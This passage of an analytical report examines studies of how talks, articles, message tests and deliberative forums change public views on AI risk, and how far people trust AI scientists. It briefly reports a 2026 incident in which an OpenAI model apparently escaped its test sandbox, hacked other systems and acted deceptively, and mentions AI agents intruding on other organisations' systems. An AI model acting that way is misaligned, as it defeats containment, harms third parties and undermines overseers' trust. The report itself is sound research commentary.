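Rising confidence could be a bad sign, because a listener who understood how widely AI researchers disagree might well feel less sure of any number. At Harvard, the largest gain in confidence, 0.8 of a point, was among people who had heard only a little about the topic before.

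The second survey could have used Kestin's material for a good test, by asking people why a model trained on human writing might be easier to align and how Soares replied to that argument.

### Early tests of articles and videos

Articles and videos are easier to test than talks, because researchers can pay people to read or watch them online. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants to reduce existential risks and make the public more aware of them, published two such tests in 2023. They are now mainly of historical interest. The group collected data for the first in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release.

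In that study, 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one news article or video about AI and extinction, 50 for each of ten items. Before and after, they listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and gave a probability that AI would do so. The mean probability rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Videos raised the probability more than articles did.

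The list is a weak measure of persuasion. Someone who lists "nuclear war" and "asteroid", watches a video about AI causing extinction and then gets the same question again needs little convincing to write "AI". The scoring was also one-sided, since it counted someone who moved AI down the list the same as someone who changed nothing. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the numbers would have changed just from asking twice.

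In an April 2023 follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. An Economist item did best on the list measure, at 52%, and two Fox News items did worst, at around 30%. Over 80% of the people who saw the Economist item had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% and 62% for the Fox items. The group concluded that reputable outlets are more effective.

The rest of its data gives that conclusion little support. The Fox video raised the mean probability of extinction by about 8 points, the same as the Economist item. Two Time magazine articles, shown to separate groups, produced the largest rise (11 points, for a piece by Yudkowsky) and one of the two smallest (about 4 points). Since both carried the same magazine's name, the difference must come from the articles or from chance, and chance matters a good deal with 50 people in each group. On the list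 measure, the Economist item led the next-highest items by two people.

### Experiments with a control group

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran a stronger kind of experiment with 1,200 Americans. Lightspeed Grants, a programme for projects on humanity's long-term future, paid for the sample. She randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

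The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI at the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance. Johanna suggests that the hopeful article worked partly by making regulation seem likely to succeed.

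Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others, even though it raised their estimates the most. Rising estimates therefore may not show that people are revising their views for good reasons.

The results should be read with some caution. Johanna tested only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the texts could have produced them. Johanna also says that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the statistics were "a bit of a mess".

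Headlines have a smaller effect. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results later. Some participants saw five headlines, each with an opening sentence or so, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or about its benefits, and the control group saw none.

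The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The study mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics fear. It found no consistent sign of this, and participants remained more worried about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw. That is somewhat reassuring for a speaker who wants to discuss both kinds of risk in one evening, although years of news coverage could distract people much more than five headlines.

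### Messages that make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the participant most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

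Jobs ranked first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last of six overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in this result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors come from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper argues that campaigns should start with harms people already recognise, then steer the resulting pressure towards laws that also reduce catastrophic risks, and the test supports that strategy. But they also think extinction from AI is a real danger, so they had no obvious wish for that message to fail.

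Their method doesn't support their conclusion that existential-risk messages are "ineffective". Participants had to choose a best and a worst message every time, so some theme was bound to come last even if all six made people more likely to act. This method ranks messages against each other but cannot show how any of them compares with no message at all. Johanna's experiment could show this, and it found that an article about catastrophic AI risk increased support for a pause, which is compatible with the ranking.

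Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd sentence, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, was enough to lower the score for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's low score to people being reluctant to think about death, having a poor grasp of exponential growth and having nothing in their own lives to compare extinction with. All three explanations are plausible, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

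The ranking held up when tested again. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Reading about extinction again did the least for their willingness to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

Two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and August 2026, suggest what may help. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers both rounds, which had separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage.

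In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a plain account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked other systems and acted deceptively. This was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and many were horrified. Warnings about catastrophic risks no longer struck them as scaremongering.

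This is the most useful of the message tests for anyone planning a talk, but it has the weakest evidence. Engagious does not name its client or say how many people took part, and it describes the findings in campaign language, as a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by openly admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber. The incident may account for most of the effect, but we can't tell how much because several things changed at once.

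Listeners can learn something from a real incident that they can't learn from a famous person's warning, because an incident gives them a sequence of events they can retell and question. But an incident can also mislead them. If a model breaks out of a test environment, that shows developers can fail to contain it, but several more things would have to happen before it threatened humanity. Participants in the second round brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a facilitator would need to find out whether they were using the films to understand the argument or as a substitute for it.

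### Different outcomes, one direction

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it, and found little immediate effect. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they also gave 100 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms from AI.

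| Study | Participants | Compared with | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a book talk | Their own earlier answers | Risk estimate, confidence, priority |
| Existential Risk Observatory, both studies | 850 people online | Their own earlier answers | Naming AI as a cause of extinction, risk estimate |
| Johanna | 1,200 people online | A control group | Perceived risk, policy support, intention to learn more |
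| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people online | A control group | Ratings of AI's capability to cause harm, and of the harm's likelihood and impact |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 readers of the risk articles | Their own earlier answers | Views on AI's social impact, safety testing and loss of control |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people online | Rival messages | Stated likelihood of acting |
| Engagious | Focus groups of unstated size | An earlier script | Reactions while listening |

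A single talk, article or video can change what people say about AI risk. In every study that asked about the danger itself, people's answers moved towards the message on at least one measure, and in the two studies with a control group, they moved more than they would have from answering a survey alone. None of the seven teams reports going back to the same people weeks later, so we don't know how long the change lasts. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read or talk more about AI risk in the next six months and found small increases, but such intentions are weak evidence of what people will do.

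Beyond that, the results are hard to combine because an event can succeed on one outcome and fail on another. Messages about extinction raise risk ratings but are poor at making people want to sign petitions. In the first round of dial tests, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a rise in support for regulation would not show that they had understood the reasons to worry. A speaker who wants signatures should probably talk about jobs and children, but one who wants the audience to understand loss of control has to explain it, even if it ranks poorly against other messages.

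Hou and colleagues came closest to testing whether people understood what they read. They gave readers a short comprehension test after each article and excluded the three out of 100 who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. The remaining 97 came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing. Although they had passed the comprehension test, their views on whether humans might lose control of AI showed no clear change.

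## What changes when citizens question experts at length

At the Harvard book event, the audience had about 13 minutes to question one speaker. A deliberative forum gives people hours or days to question several experts and argue over the answers among themselves, so it ought to be a better way to learn a difficult subject. Organisers of several forums on AI surveyed participants before and after, and found that they generally became more favourable to AI, whereas the Harvard audience left with higher estimates of the danger.

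Some fears about AI are exaggerated, so people who become less worried may have understood it better. They may also be less worried only because they spent a weekend hearing about its uses. To tell which, we need to look at what each forum discussed and what its organisers measured.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin's Deliberative Poll follows a fixed procedure. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll on how AI chatbots should behave towards their users, held in October 2023 by Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs.

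1. **Sampling.** The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 4,000 adults in each of four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States) and asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions.
2. **First survey.** The same interviews recorded people's opinions before they had read or discussed anything.
3. **Vetted briefing.** Participants received background material with arguments for and against each policy proposal. An advisory committee had checked it.
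4. **Small groups.** Participants discussed the proposals by video. Software ran the meetings by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken and intervening when someone was uncivil.
5. **Questions to competing experts.** Each group agreed on questions, and panels of experts with differing views answered them in front of everyone. The weekend alternated between small groups and these sessions.
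6. **Second survey.** Participants answered the same questions again.
7. **Control group.** The organisers did not invite about a quarter of the interested people to the forum. These people received no briefing and attended nothing, but they answered both surveys.

The control group shows how far opinions would have drifted anyway.

### Norway's poll on AI in public services

Norwegian researchers and Fishkin's team held a Deliberative Poll on AI in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants were asked to consider three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. At the time, officials made all three decisions themselves. Arnesen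 explains in *Enhancing public sector AI* that an AI model could, for example, predict how long somebody would be off sick, which would help staff decide whom to invite.

The poll had 207 participants. 118 of them discussed AI for five hours, while the other 89 discussed carbon capture and storage as a control group. This is a better comparison than one with people who stayed at home, because both groups read a briefing and spent the same amount of time. If a pleasant day with researchers made people view everything more favorably, the carbon group would have come to view AI more favorably too.

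The figures below come from the supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). They use a scale from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support), where 4 is neutral.

| Support for using AI in | AI group, before | AI group, after | Carbon group, before | Carbon group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
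| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Parole | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

On parole, the AI group began slightly opposed and ended slightly in favour. These are large movements for one day.

The evidence about knowledge is weaker because participants rated their own. On a five-point scale where 5 means very good knowledge, the AI group's average rating of its knowledge of AI rose from 2.4 to 2.8, still a little below "somewhat good knowledge", while the carbon group's barely changed. The physics students in the Harvard study misjudged how much they had learned from a lecture, and people who have just spent five hours on a subject could easily do the same.

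Participants also rated their knowledge of how Norway currently settles refugees and chooses people for sick-leave meetings. Relative to the carbon group, these ratings each rose by about half a point, more than the rating for knowledge of AI (0.4). This could also explain the growing support, because people who learn how laborious the present system is might welcome a computer without knowing any more about how it could go wrong.

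Arnesen and colleagues nevertheless treat the poll as experimental support for a link between knowledge and approval. The event raised both, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other, because nobody received the knowledge without the rest of the event. Their research project, described in fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), also found that Norwegian public administrators report knowing more about AI than other citizens and support it more. But administrators differ from the public in many ways besides knowledge.

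The participants were also unusual. The researchers drew 24,001 people from the national population register, and fewer than one in a hundred took part. Of those who did, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. The team found essentially the same effects after adjusting for age, gender and county, but it did not adjust for education.

### What people learned at Meta's forum

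Meta's October 2023 forum was much larger, with 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control groups. It took place less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and about 40% of participants had never used a chatbot of that kind. The forum is still valuable because the organisers tested what people knew instead of only asking how informed they felt.

The test's five questions covered subjects such as what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (produce false or nonsensical output) and what data it is trained on. The table gives the average share of participants who answered correctly and the share who thought AI had a positive impact.

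| Country | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | AI has a positive impact, before | AI has a positive impact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 41% | 50% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The question about hallucinations produced the biggest gain everywhere. In Germany, the share who answered it correctly rose from 39.5% to 60%. Participants also chose "don't know" less often, so Chang and colleagues suggested that many were learning something new rather than correcting a mistake.

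The gains are real but modest for a whole weekend. The briefing contained all the answers, but the average American still got half the questions wrong. Only 24% of Americans and 21% of Spaniards could say what kind of data large language models learn from. In Brazil, slightly fewer people chose the right definition of how chatbots work after the weekend than before it. Chang and colleagues report these results only for participants, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice or from using a chatbot in the meantime.

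Meta held another forum in October 2024, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 900 participants. The result was similar. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, participants' knowledge of some facts improved, but they still found the more technical ones difficult, including those about hallucinations. In several countries they also came to see AI as much more beneficial.

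Participants at the 2023 forum also heard about AI's harms. Across the four countries, the statement that gained the most agreement was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. Agreement with it rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. In Germany, a statement about privacy and data security gained the most. Participants became more positive about AI overall while learning about these two present harms, and the two changes are consistent.

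None of this tested whether they understood AI risk, because a person could answer all five questions correctly without ever having heard of loss of control.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Chang and colleagues do use the control group for the policy proposals, which people rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to give them the best experience, even without telling them.

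American participants gave this an average of 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 after it, a fall of 0.96. The American control group, which had discussed nothing, went from 5.14 to 4.77, a fall of 0.37. The difference-in-differences is the first change minus the second:

(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues report −0.595 because they calculated it from unrounded averages. Without a control group, they would have attributed the whole fall of 0.96 to the forum, even though people who never attended showed a fall more than a third as large.

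Subtracting the control group's change can also mislead. In Spain, participants became about 0.5 points more willing to let chatbots use past conversations when the user knows about it, while the control group, who stayed at home, became 0.4 points less willing for no obvious reason. The published effect is therefore 0.9 points, and almost half of it comes from the control group's change.

Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 such comparisons (36 proposals in each country) were statistically significant. If the forum had had no effect, about seven would have been significant by chance. So the forum did change opinions, though on most proposals any effect was too small to detect.

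### The people who stayed away

Difference-in-differences works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. There is reason to doubt this for Meta's forum, because 38.9% of the people invited took part and completed the second survey, while 73.8% of the control group completed it.

The gap makes sense because a survey takes minutes and the forum took a weekend. But the participants are therefore the keenest two-fifths of the people invited, while the controls are closer to a cross-section of everyone who had expressed interest. People willing to spend a weekend talking about chatbots may well have been about to try one anyway.

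Chang and colleagues checked whether the two groups started with similar opinions. In Brazil, Spain and the United States they did, differing significantly on three proposals at most. In Germany they differed on 13 of the 36 proposals, though mostly by less than a point. These results are somewhat reassuring, but two people can start with the same opinion and differ in how ready they are to change it. Weighting the sample to match the population by age, gender and education has a similar limit, because it cannot adjust for curiosity.

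The organisers sent the second survey only to people who attended. Sending it to everyone they had invited would have dealt with most of the self-selection problem. Suppose the forum shifted American attendees by 0.595 on the question about past conversations and had no effect on absentees. The average shift among all invited Americans, of whom 40.6% took part, would then be about 0.24. Self-selection could not explain this smaller shift if the organisers had assigned people to the two groups at random.

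Norway's poll largely avoids the difficulty because its control group also had to turn up for five hours. Its results from 118 participants are therefore in some ways better evidence than Meta's from 1,545.

### Belgium's three weekends

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened 60 citizens for three weekends to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Their attitudes changed more than those of participants in any of Meta's forums. These averages, out of 5, come from the Belgian presidency's 2024 report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

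| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to the employment sector | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |

In the organisers' own figures, trust rose from 2.6 to 3.8, an increase of 1.2 points, or 46% of the starting score. They wrongly describe this as "a rise of 26%". They may have meant 1.2 as a share of the five points available, but that would be 24%.

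There was no control group, so nobody can say how 60 similar Belgians would have answered in April without the panel. The organisers acknowledge that the figures apply only to the participants. Still, a shift this big over two months is unlikely to be drift alone. General goodwill does not explain it well either, because trust in politics and the Belgian government barely rose, and trust in the European institutions fell slightly.

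The first weekend may explain more. Belgium's foreign minister and a senior official from the ministry opened it, and then the citizens watched demonstrations of AI in 15 fields, including health, defence, the media and finding people jobs. Experts answered their questions the next day. The organisers began this way because they thought a formal presentation on AI and its challenges would have imposed a framework on the discussion. But the demonstrations imposed one too, because they showed systems doing what their makers intended. The hardest questions about AI risk concern systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

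The organisers also deliberately left out how AI works, because they saw the citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". This fits the dialogue model and is fair to people who came to say what kind of society they want. But it makes loss of control nearly impossible to discuss properly, because the argument depends on how developers train models and how little they understand the result. The citizens seem to have wanted more explanation, since they wrote in their final text that people need to understand where an AI system's data comes from and how developers train it.

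The score for jobs is the strangest result. By the end, the citizens' average agreement that AI threatened employment was 1.5 out of 5, which suggests that almost all of them disagreed. Yet the text they approved that weekend warns of lost pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. They had learned of an estimate that AI would change the jobs of about 60% of workers and eliminate 7% of jobs. Someone who arrived expecting mass unemployment could reasonably find that reassuring and still worry about the 7%. Or the citizens may have thought the survey question was about the economy as a whole. A single follow-up question about why they had changed their minds would have helped a great deal.

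Participants made modest claims about their own learning, though some who had never used AI reported learning a lot. Participants mainly complained that citizens know little about how AI is developing, given how fast it is spreading, and they asked for a large effort to inform the public.

### Forums since October 2025

The newer forums cover more recent technology, but their subjects are still practical. In October 2025 Fishkin's lab held a national Deliberative Poll in the United States, with 202 participants from across the country and a control group of 273, plus 52 participants from Colorado and a control group of 67. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the proposals came from a Colorado consumer law on software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. Generative AI was outside its scope.

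A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked the idea of agents doing low-risk tasks but were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get the user's approval before completing an action.

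Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) has two guiding questions, how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Its subject came closer than any other forum's to the technical problem of controlling AI. Participants discussed how much a system should do without a person's permission, which is a question about control that anyone can understand. But requiring approval protects people only if the agent waits for it. In 2026, after the forum had met, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and acted deceptively, which shows why people can't assume that an agent will wait.

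Meta and Stanford also ran forums that month on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *AI Wearables*). The lab's June 2026 report on the American forum covers the use of AI glasses in public and at work, and the trade-offs of sharing data.

The Swiss assembly of November 2025 is more revealing, because its organisers asked about loss of control beforehand. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days, chosen from 734 people surveyed earlier. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 63% of those surveyed were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Fewer were worried about job losses (59%), and more about hacking and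 other malicious uses (81%).

The assembly then narrowed its concerns to five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, distinguishing human creations from AI ones, and responsible use. Uncontrollable AI was not on the list, but participants still raised the concern in the preamble, where they describe AI as a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on its power to make decisions by itself. None of the 20 final proposals addresses the danger of a system that its developers cannot correct.

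Thirty-nine participants completed a survey at the end, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI. There was no control group, but views moved in the same direction in Norway, Belgium and Meta's forums.

### Do views follow the agenda?

A simple explanation for all this is that people's views follow whatever they have been discussing. People give higher estimates of the probability of extinction after talking about it for an hour, and they trust AI more after a weekend of seeing it help nurses. If so, a fall in worry at these forums is weak evidence about whether the original worry was justified.

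The agendas fit this explanation well.

| Forum | What participants mainly discussed | Nearest point to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | Refugees, sick leave, parole | Whether AI should help make official decisions |
| Meta, 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | Whether chatbots should be predictable |
| Belgium, 2024 | AI's effects on work, health, education, democracy and the environment | Keeping a "human in the loop" |
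| Meta, 2024 | How agents should remember and help users | Whether agents should act without telling users |
| AI agents, 2025 | Which tasks to give agents, and with what safeguards | Requiring a user's approval |
| Switzerland, 2025 | The state, education, work, copyright, responsible use | Limits on AI's power to decide alone |

Loss of control over advanced AI was not a main subject in any of these forums, in Stanford's poll on the Colorado law, or in the forums on smart glasses.

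Some of the detailed results are harder to explain if participants simply absorbed a cheerful mood. At Meta's 2023 forum, people in all four countries turned against the secret use of past conversations, even as they became more positive about AI in general. In three of the countries, the shift against secret use was significantly larger than in the control group. In Belgium, participants' trust changed, but the demonstrations can hardly have persuaded them that AI had many useful applications, since nearly everyone already agreed with that at the start.

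Familiarity with chatbots could explain that change. Among participants in Meta's 2023 forum, the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. A person who tries a chatbot and finds it helpful, and occasionally silly, may stop thinking of AI as sinister. That is a reasonable reaction to the chatbot, but experience with it is poor evidence of what a much more capable system might do.

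It is also possible that participants were too afraid at first and that good information corrected this. The Belgian figures on jobs might be an example. The researchers tend to favour some version of this view. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, starts from the premise that Deliberative Polling can make people more optimistic about AI, then asks which groups it affects most.

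The agenda explanation seems most convincing in a limited form. When people answer a survey question about whether "AI" has a positive impact, they have to decide what to think of, and those who have just spent two days on chatbots will probably think of chatbots. They can give a sincere, well-informed answer without considering cyberattacks or superintelligence. On this account, participants at Meta's forum used what they had learned about chatbots to answer a broader question.

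Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They could invite people to a forum without saying which aspect of AI it would cover, then randomly assign them to three groups. One would discuss AI in public services, another loss of control with experts who disagree about it, and the third carbon capture, as in Norway. Everybody would answer the same questions about all kinds of AI risk. If the agenda shapes people's views, the first group should become calmer and the second more worried. If deliberation mainly corrects exaggerated fears, the first two groups should both become calmer. None of the forums described here compared two agendas on AI in this way.

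### Balanced about what?

The organisers take great care over balance, which is a serious answer to the charge that their agenda is slanted. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Fishkin stresses that participants at the 2023 forum weighed the pros and cons of every proposal and questioned competing experts. Academics and two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were among those who checked the briefing for the forum on AI agents. Belgium had an oversight committee, and participants in Switzerland scored EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

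These precautions matter, and they probably explain why participants in Meta's forum left knowing more about bias and privacy, neither of which flatters the industry. But they only help balance the arguments about each proposal and don't cover how the proposals are chosen. A committee can ensure that the case for and against humanlike chatbots is fair without ever asking why the forum is about humanlike chatbots. Participants can judge whether the facilitator treated them fairly, but they will also have difficulty noticing that a topic was left out.

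Sponsors therefore have considerable influence even when they behave well. Meta has paid attention to what the public thinks about chatbots and smart glasses, both of which it makes. EPFL organised the Swiss assembly and supplied its main expert, and the assembly proposed, among other things, lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. There is no sign of manipulation in either case. Participants may have thought of EPFL because they had just spent four days there.

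Organisers can also fairly say that these forums had a different purpose. Meta wanted to know how to design its products, and Norway's researchers wanted to know which uses of AI citizens would accept. It makes sense to ask people about upcoming decisions, and a forum that does so does not fail because it leaves out superintelligence. But it would be a mistake to cite the resulting calm as the public's considered judgment on AI risk as a whole.

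Loss of control did not become a main theme in Belgium or Switzerland, although both countries went some way towards the obvious remedy of letting citizens set the agenda. The Belgians chose their own themes after the demonstrations, and the Swiss chose their five issues after hearing from experts and politicians. The Swiss left it out despite the concern in the earlier survey, and the task may have been part of the reason. The organisers had asked for concrete proposals for Swiss politicians and society, and it is much easier to propose a label for human-made art than to say what Switzerland should do about a model in California that its developers cannot control.

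## Whether a trusted partner makes a scientist more believable

Unlike people at a deliberative forum, someone who sees a joint appearance on the news can't test the experts by questioning them, and most people know too little about AI to check what a speaker tells them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in summer 2026. In it, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but the average score was 48% when people were asked to judge 12 statements about AI. Listeners therefore rely a good deal on how credible they find the speaker.

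Supporters of joint appearances can argue that a church or civic group makes an AI scientist easier to believe. The argument has three premises:

1. Many people distrust AI scientists.
2. They have more trust in their own institutions, such as a church or a union.
3. Some of that trust carries over to a scientist who appears alongside the institution.

### What people think of AI scientists

The best evidence of distrust comes from surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used them to compare American opinion of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Between 1,500 and 1,750 adults answered each survey. The team asked about climate science in November 2023, and about both AI and science in general in February 2024 and again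 a year later.

People rated 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, self-correction and benefit. The table gives average scores for some of the statements, and a higher score always means a better opinion.

| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
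| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Catch their mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |

AI scientists had the worst overall score, and it did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI by then. Walter and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists' score on that measure was their lowest in both years and showed their widest gap with climate scientists. But this belief explains only part of the difference between AI scientists and scientists in general, because that gap in 2025 was slightly wider on trustworthiness (0.59 of a point) and personal benefit (0.54) than on unintended consequences (0.52).

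"Distrust" is also a strong word for a trustworthiness score of 2.97, which is almost at the middle of the scale. The public could be undecided, or split between people who trust AI scientists and people who don't. Either way, the pattern fits the argument for joint appearances fairly well. People think AI scientists are competent but have doubts about their values and trustworthiness, and a church is better placed to vouch for someone's character than for their technical ability.

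However, people who distrust AI scientists may still believe their warnings. Someone who thinks AI science causes unintended consequences already agrees with part of a researcher's warning about loss of control. That person might believe the warning but dismiss the same researcher's reassurances. The Annenberg surveys measured opinions of scientists rather than belief in particular claims, so they don't show whether this happens.

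People's opinions of AI scientists depend less on politics than their opinions of other scientists do. In 2025, political ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and, in 2023, 31% for climate scientists. After controlling for ideology and other media use, Walter and colleagues also found that people who followed Christian media did not think worse of AI scientists than others did. A church audience may therefore be no more suspicious of AI scientists than any other audience.

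In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead author Dror Walter said that AI had not become a partisan subject in the United States, "at least not yet". By summer 2026, Rutgers researchers reported that Democrats and Republicans had "switched places" on a measure of confidence, although majorities of both still wanted strict regulation. A partner with a strong political identity could win over its own supporters and put off everyone else.

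### Whom people trust about AI

In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", while 34% trusted them "not at all". The published results omit the share who trusted chief executives "some", so the exact gap between them and the other groups is unclear.

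Surveys by the Pew Research Center are consistent with this. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests in November 2026, the lowest share for any group in the survey. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reported in January that most Americans trusted scientists to do so, though fewer than before the COVID-19 pandemic.

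The word "independent" in Morning Consult's question probably matters a great deal. A university researcher starts with an advantage that an AI company's employee lacks, and may need little help from a church. A company researcher has more to gain from a trusted partner, but the partner takes a bigger risk.

Whom people trust on AI varies by audience. When Morning Consult asked whose judgment on regulating AI people would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% were unsure. Among daily AI users, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. A bishop's presence may do little to make a scientist more believable to an audience of software developers.

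The evidence about religious leaders is much weaker. The published results of the May poll include no figure for trust in clergy to make decisions about AI. They show that only 7% of people would accept AI replacing clergy, compared with 17% for customer service staff, but someone can want human clergy without trusting what they say about AI.

Another Morning Consult survey, the *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), shows why general trust in institutions is a poor guide. It measures net trust to use AI responsibly, the share of people who trust someone minus the share who don't. People gave themselves +16, family members +7 and friends +5. AI companies scored −14 and news organisations −22, so an institution outside the AI industry is not necessarily more trusted on AI than the industry is.

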